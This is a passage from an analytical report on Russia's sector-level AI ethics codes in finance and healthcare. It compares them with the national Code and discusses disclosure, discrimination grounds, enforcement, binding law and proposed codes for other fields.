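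The Bank of Russia (2025) reported that 21% of firms already used AI and another 29% planned to introduce it within three years. A further 15% were running pilots, and 35% had no plans to use AI. Insurers led, with 60% using it regularly, compared with 24% of credit institutions. However, 11 of the 12 systemically important banks used or were testing AI in credit scoring.

Firms were already doing well on some of the code's measures. Of those using or piloting AI, 88% let clients switch to an employee. Some actively offered this option, but others waited for the client to ask, and some made the client write to customer support.

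Risk management was much weaker. Of the 91 firms using or piloting AI, 66% had no special rules for its risks, and 42% did not assess and classify the risk levels of their models. Among regular users, only 8% listed a database of risk events among their procedures, and 41% kept no count of AI incidents. More than three quarters of the firms using or piloting AI nevertheless believed they had almost no incidents, while a few counted thousands. The Bank concluded that firms understood the word "incident" differently.

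The survey coincided with the code, so its results are a baseline against which later surveys could measure change. The survey relies on firms' self-reports.

### Criticisms and the Bank's plans

Two months after the code appeared, Kuznetsov (2025) collected experts' opinions for the trade magazine *Bankovskoye Obozreniye*. Most welcomed the code, but several doubted it would change much. Dmitry Zboroshenko of the IT company Softline expected firms to interpret the principles differently and argued that no code can guarantee compliance without control mechanisms. Nikita Khudov, deputy head of the AI Alliance, called it a first step and wanted the market to help turn its principles into practical mechanisms. Yulia Sedchenko of Fromtech found some provisions too broad and pointed out that even voluntary measures cost money.

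In November 2025, the Bank of Russia set out plans to monitor whether firms follow the code, find out why they ignore particular recommendations, and amend the text if necessary. It also wants industry associations to help compile a collection of best practices, with examples of real services matched to the clauses they satisfy. Separate guides would cover subjects that need more detail, and the next could be on risk management.

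Monitoring by questionnaire is still a weak form of control, especially when firms cannot agree on what an incident is. Larisa Karpan of Angara Security said the regulator's checks will be a formality unless it has specialist staff of its own. The Bank's announced plans for the code do not include hiring such staff. Gleb Kalkutin of PIX Robotics thought supervisors could manage with less technical expertise if they judged systems by their results. For loans, a supervisor might compare refusal rates and successful complaints across groups of clients, without inspecting the model.

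Denis Khleborodov of Cloud X had the opposite worry, that the recommendations might become binding, as some of the Bank's cybersecurity advice had. The Bank has confirmed that this is possible, stating that one aim of its monitoring is to decide whether to put some recommendations into regulations, above all those that reduce risk. Banks already have binding rules on model risk, the risk of errors in building and using models. These rules cover AI models, but they are fairly general and do not apply to other kinds of financial firm.

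In May 2026, after a consultation with 112 respondents, the Bank confirmed that it is keeping to soft regulation for now, according to Business Magazine's *CB Announces Soft Regulation and Trusted Data-Sharing Platforms for AI* (2026). The Bank of Russia's *AI in finance* (2026) announced that the market already follows the code's recommendations and that the collection of best practices would come in 2026. The claim that the market already follows the code is hard to reconcile with the survey. Firms may have improved their risk management in the ten months since, but the announcement includes no new figures to show it.

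### The security recommendations of June 2026

The first detailed guide, the Bank's *Методические рекомендации* on information security (2026), came out on 16 June 2026. It is meant to give firms a common approach to the security part of the fourth principle, and it is also advisory. It recommends that firms assess security risks using the eight factors from the code and consider possible consequences, including violations of people's rights and instability in the financial system. Including these consequences partly corrects the code's emphasis on the firm's own losses.

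The guide is also more specific than the code about human control. The code recommends only "control" by employees, while the guide says a person should validate the results and be able to change them when AI automatically carries out operations in a critical process, such as payments or accounting, and the firm rates the security risk as high. However, the firm assigns this rating itself, and the guide's examples of critical processes do not include lending.

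Other recommendations deal with outside suppliers. Many firms depend on them, and 37% in the 2025 survey used only third-party models. A firm should develop its own method for judging the security of a supplier's model. The Bank of Russia's *AI security in finance* (2026) notes that a supplier can earn trust by taking part in a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. Contracts should make the supplier liable for security breaches in its service and oblige it to report incidents promptly. If the supplier trains a model on the firm's data, the firm should hand over only cleaned, anonymised, synthetic or specially prepared datasets. The deputy head responsible for information security should draw up and supervise the firm's policy on all this.

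Large banks have since begun to endorse the code formally. VTB signed a memorandum of accession in August 2026, CNews reported in *ВТБ присоединился к Кодексу этики ИИ Банка России* (2026). The information letter contains no procedure for joining, and a bank can follow the recommendations without signing anything. By joining, a bank also signals that it is ready to share its experience with AI and help develop industry standards, according to NewsProm's *Банки присоединяются к Кодексу нейросетевой этики ЦБ* (2026). The Bank of Russia needs that cooperation because the examples in its collection of best practices have to come from the firms themselves.

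## How closely the sector codes follow the national Code, and what force they have

The national Code provides for documents on single sectors, but the healthcare and finance codes may not all derive from it. There are now several sector codes, and they differ in what they cite, who wrote them and how closely their rules match the national Code's. For healthcare, Global Digital Forum lists a code among the documents developed "based on the Code".

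### What the codes cite and who wrote them

The Alliance health code is the most closely tied to the national Code. It came from the Commission's medical working group, and the Alliance publishes it on the national Code's website. According to the AI Alliance, a signing ceremony took place on 25 April, more than a year before the joint draft appeared. This suggests that the 30 listed organisations signed the Alliance's text, not the draft. Most of the working group's members come from technology companies, including the medical AI developers Webiomed and Cels, and a few come from universities and research centres.

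The Ministry health code has no such documented tie. GxP News does not name the Alliance among those who worked on it, and it is unclear from the announcement whether the code cites the national Code. All three of its principles have counterparts in the national Code, but this is weak evidence of a link because doctors had duties of patient safety and confidentiality long before anyone wrote about AI ethics. The two sides shared at least one expert, Alexander Gusev of Webiomed, who co-wrote the guidelines on clinical trials for a Ministry institute and belongs to the Commission's medical group. Ideas could have passed between them through such people, but nothing published shows that Gusev worked on the Ministry's code.

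The AI Alliance is a co-author of the joint health code, which gives the Ministry's side its first direct link to the national Code's administrators. The Alliance's announcement of the draft still does not mention the national Code by name.

It is hardest to tell how closely the finance code follows the national Code. The Bank of Russia's letter and code never mention the national Code. They cite only the National AI Strategy and the Bank's own January 2025 recommendations on good conduct in the financial market. But four months later, the Bank said in its 2025 paper that it had taken the national Code's provisions into account, and attributed them to the Alliance in a footnote. The Bank said it had also drawn on international practice, the specifics of financial firms, its earlier consultation and talks with the market.

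The Bank knew of such codes when it planned its own. Its 2023 paper mentioned Russian market participants who had voluntarily come together to apply ethical principles to AI, a description that fits the national Code's signatories. In its 2024 report on the consultation, the Bank considered adding provisions on finance to existing cross-sector codes. There is no sign that the Alliance or the Commission helped draft the finance code, although Sber, an Alliance member, may well have been among the firms the Bank consulted.

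The finance code has hardly any of the features peculiar to the national Code. It does not use the term "AI actor", forbid firms to hand moral choices to a system, or put the development of the technology above competition. Both codes include human-centricity, fairness, transparency and security, but this is weak evidence that the Bank borrowed from the national Code, because similar principles appear in the recommendations on AI that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted in 2019.

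Its chapter on risk is closer to guidance from IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators, which the Bank summarised in 2023. IOSCO wanted firms to put a senior manager in charge of AI, test and monitor their systems, control data quality and understand how far they depend on outside suppliers. The national Code therefore probably influenced the Bank's general outlook more than its detailed rules.

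Both codes also trace back to the first edition of the National AI Strategy, which called for ethical rules on how people interact with AI. The Alliance wrote the national Code after that edition. The Strategy now aims for at least 80% of citizens to trust AI by 2030, so every state body that deals with AI has a reason to write about trust, independent of the national Code.

### Telling people that AI is in use

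The national Code only recommends telling users about AI, and only where the system affects human rights or critical areas of their lives. The Commission rejected a universal requirement because disclosure "may be unjustified" in many situations and the use of AI is already evident in others.

The finance code accepts only the second of these reasons. It recommends that a firm tell clients whenever it uses AI to serve them, unless this is obvious from the circumstances. Suppose a bank uses AI to sort clients' letters before an employee answers them. The national Code would probably not recommend a notice, because sorting letters rarely affects anyone's rights, but the finance code would, because the client cannot see that AI is involved. Both codes would recommend a notice for a loan decision, since access to credit can reasonably count as a critical area.

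In healthcare, the joint draft provides for informing patients, and the Alliance's summary mentions no exceptions. An exception for obvious uses would matter little, because software that marks an X-ray usually works out of the patient's sight. The rule's practical value depends on details missing from the summary. A hospital could tell each patient which system examined the scan, or it could put one general sentence about AI in the admission papers, which few patients would notice.

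On this question, the sector codes therefore go further than the national Code, whose clause on sector documents allows this. They also go further than the Commission's answer, which is still on the AI Alliance's site.

### Grounds of discrimination

The finance code and the national Code name different grounds of discrimination:

| Ground | National Code | Finance code |
|---|---|---|
| Race and nationality | Yes | Yes |
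| Religion | Yes | Yes |
| Politics | Political views | Membership of political parties |
| Language | No | Yes |
| Membership of public associations | No | Yes |
| Sex | Yes | No |
| Age | Yes | No |
| Social and economic status | Yes | No |
| Information about private life | Yes | No |

The published accounts of the Ministry health code and the joint draft do not list any grounds.

Some of the Bank's omissions are easy to explain. A lender would struggle to assess whether applicants will repay without considering their economic status, and life insurers set prices by age. It is harder to see why sex should matter for a consumer loan. The Bank's list is open-ended, so a firm may add sex to it, but the code does not require or encourage this.

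The national Code addresses the same problem by making an exception for differences in treatment that an AI actor openly declares, so a lender that considers age would have to disclose this. The finance code is looser on this point. It recommends informing clients about the risks and conditions of using AI, but does not make the use of age or sex conditional on a declaration.

The Bank is stricter in another respect. The national Code's main duty covers only intentional discrimination, and its list of factors belongs to a weaker provision, which encourages AI actors to create and use tools that detect and prevent discrimination. The Bank recommends that firms leave the listed factors out of their decisions, whatever their intentions. But leaving a factor out does not guarantee equal treatment. A model that does not use an applicant's nationality may still reject one ethnic group more often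 because it uses the applicant's address. The kind of tools the national Code encourages could detect this by comparing results across groups, but a lender would first need to know which group each applicant belongs to.

A bank that has signed the national Code, as Sber has, should in principle follow both lists. Sber may consider an applicant's economic status if it openly declares this, but a declaration would not release it from the Bank of Russia's recommendation to ignore nationality and religion.

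### What happens to an organisation that ignores a code

The Bank of Russia's 2023 paper distinguishes self-regulation, in which market participants write their own rules without a regulator's direct involvement, from soft regulation in a narrower sense, in which a regulator issues non-binding rules meant to influence conduct. The national Code and the Alliance health code are closer to self-regulation, although the state supports the national Code. The finance code is soft regulation in the narrower sense, and the joint health code would mix the two.

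The national Code applies to organisations that sign it, and the heaviest penalty is removal from the register. Anyone can report an unethical use of AI to the Commission through the Code's website, and the Commission promises to review the message and reply. The site's news, which goes back to 2021, is mostly about signings, new recommendations and award ceremonies, and includes no removals. The two answers published under common questions concern general issues, not the conduct of any organisation. The Alliance health code also relies on signatures, and nothing published suggests that anyone has checked how its signatories behave.

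The Bank of Russia's recommendations apply to financial firms whether or not they sign anything. The Bank calls its code advisory, but it also supervises the firms, so they have practical reasons to stay on good terms with it. In its 2024 report, the Bank suggested that participating in an ethics code could count as part of a firm's system for managing AI risks. A bank that ignored the code might then have to explain what it does instead. This informal pressure is likely to be weaker on a small microlender than on a large bank that deals with the regulator constantly.

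State hospitals are used to following the Ministry of Health's instructions and may treat an ethics code as one of them, whatever its legal status. Private developers have less reason to do so unless they need the Ministry's goodwill. It is unclear whether organisations would sign the joint code or the Ministry would just recommend it to everyone.

Evidence of compliance exists only for finance, and it is limited. In its 2025 survey, the Bank of Russia grouped the measures under the first four principles by whether more than 80%, between 50% and 80%, or fewer than 50% of regular AI users followed them. It did not do this for risk management because it considered an overall verdict impossible without a detailed analysis of each firm. It also called these counts only a starting point, since one firm may follow a recommendation well and another badly. Both reservations apply to its later claim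 that the market already follows the code.

There is no published case of a sanction under any of these codes.

### Where binding law takes over

Many of the most serious questions about AI in hospitals and banks do not depend on ethics codes at all.

Personal data is the clearest example. The finance code makes a recommendation about using clients' data to develop AI, but the law determines whether a bank may pass that data to anyone else. The Bank of Russia's 2025 paper says a bank needs a specific legal basis to do so, such as the client's consent, which is often difficult to obtain. The Bank of Russia would like a new legal basis for "trusted intermediaries", secure platforms where several firms could train a model on their combined data without removing it from the platform.

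A law of August 2024 provides for organisations to supply anonymised personal data to a state information system, where developers can train models. The system must not receive banking or insurance secrets. Private organisations have to wait a year for access to new data, and may use it only to improve state and municipal administration. The joint health code's provisions on sharing health data between sectors will have to stay within such limits.

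In medicine, developers must register their devices and run clinical trials whether or not they have signed a code. The law also governs liability for mistakes. In the *Izvestia* report *Юрист оценила возможную ответственность за ошибки ИИ в медицине* (Batalina, 2026), the lawyer Kristina Vysotskaya said that AI may serve only as an auxiliary tool and that the doctor remains responsible for the decision. She also warned that medical staff who neglect examinations could face recourse claims, in which whoever has paid compensation recovers the money from the person at fault. The principle that the doctor has the leading role therefore comes with a risk of liability, even for doctors who have little time to check the software's output.

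In finance, the binding rules on model risk apply only to credit institutions. In the 2023 consultation, however, 80% of respondents supported recommending a similar approach to other financial firms, adapted to their size and business.

The Forum analytical centre (2025) studied ten foreign jurisdictions in *Искусственный интеллект на финансовом рынке* and concluded that documents on AI, including voluntary ones, already serve as a basis for liability or may do so in future. But all its examples of actual penalties come from binding laws, and it only predicts that ethics codes could lead to liability. More immediately, a firm can make the finance code's recommendations binding on a contractor by writing the code into their contract.

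### The dispute over voluntary codes

Similar duties are enforceable in some other countries. According to Forum, South Korea's AI law provides for fines of up to 30 million won (about $20,700) if, for example, a company fails to tell consumers that a product is based on AI. In the European Union, the most serious breaches of the AI Act can cost a company €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover. A Russian bank that doesn't explain why it refused credit may still be following the finance code, but the Bank of Russia reported in 2023 that American regulators held that a lender must give specific reasons for a refusal, even if a complex algorithm made the decision.

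Fedotov argues that Russian law lags behind AI in healthcare and has no clear, consistent approach to it, which leaves patients' constitutional rights inadequately protected. On this view, a code cannot fill the gap, because patients cannot sue a hospital for breaking it.

The main arguments for voluntary codes are that they are proportionate to the risks and quick to update. The Bank argued in 2023 that some AI risks need no regulatory intervention, that recommendations or self-regulation can limit others, and that only the rest require binding rules. Excessive rules in finance could also hold back AI in other industries. By late 2025 the Bank considered the main trend to be AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human supervision, but its four-month-old code had no provisions specifically about them. The Bank can add some by sending out a new letter, whereas a law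 would have to go through parliament.

Voluntary documents can still take longer than planned. The Ministry and the Alliance missed their own August 2026 deadline for the joint health code, even though parliament was not involved.

The argument from speed is also much stronger for some provisions than for others. Methods of testing a model or labelling generated video may be out of date in two years, so it makes sense to keep them in recommendations. But new kinds of model do not change a patient's interest in knowing that software read a scan, or a borrower's interest in knowing why a bank refused a loan. The American rule on refusals applies to any method of scoring, so new technology does not make it obsolete. Russia could put a few duties to disclose such information into law and leave the technical detail to codes, which would fit the technology-neutral approach the Bank says it prefers.

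### Codes for other fields

More sector codes are likely. In May 2026, the Bank of Russia supported keeping cross-sector AI regulation as a general framework because industries differ in their risks and in how much they use AI. A general framework would let each industry write its own details.

The Commission already has working groups on education, justice and journalism to form its position on ethical regulation in each field. The education group is the furthest along, since its field already has a draft code. The draft is labelled a "sector annex", which ties it to the national Code more explicitly than anything in the finance code does. Anastasia Ugleva of HSE University and Daria Chirva of ITMO University head the group, which also includes members from Yandex and a private school.

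Elena Avakyan, of the Federal Chamber of Lawyers, heads the justice group. Its members come from Sber, legal technology firms, universities and a city court in the Amur region. The Commission's regulations prevent it from considering how judicial bodies implement the national Code, so any code the group writes will have a major gap and could address lawyers and software developers more easily than judges. The journalism group consists largely of university staff and people from technology and media organisations.

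Another proposal came from a company. In November 2026, the insurer SberStrakhovanie, part of the Sber group, called for a single code on AI in medical insurance, to be agreed with the whole industry. Open Systems (2026), an IT publisher, reported the plan in *В «Сбере» предложили ввести кодекс ИИ для медстрахования*. Natalia Kharina, the company's director of medical insurance, proposed five principles:

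- Insurers protect personal and medical data.
- The code sets clear limits on which tasks insurers may leave to algorithms.
- The use of AI does not lead to unjustified refusals or delays in medical care.
- Insurers regularly check algorithms for errors and bias.
- Clients understand how AI affects decisions, who is responsible for them and how to appeal.

The principle on refusals and delays is the most valuable addition because it directly concerns harm to the patient. But Kharina also wants AI to analyse clients' doctor visits and test results, with their permission, to spot health risks and recommend what to do. An insurer that knows about such risks has a commercial reason to charge more or refuse cover, and none of the five principles, as reported, prohibits either.

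The finance code already covers medical insurers, and the joint health code may also cover them if they use AI on patients' records. For an insurer that has also signed the national Code, a medical insurance code would be the fourth to apply. The national Code has no rule on which code prevails when they differ, for example on whether an insurer must tell clients that it uses AI.
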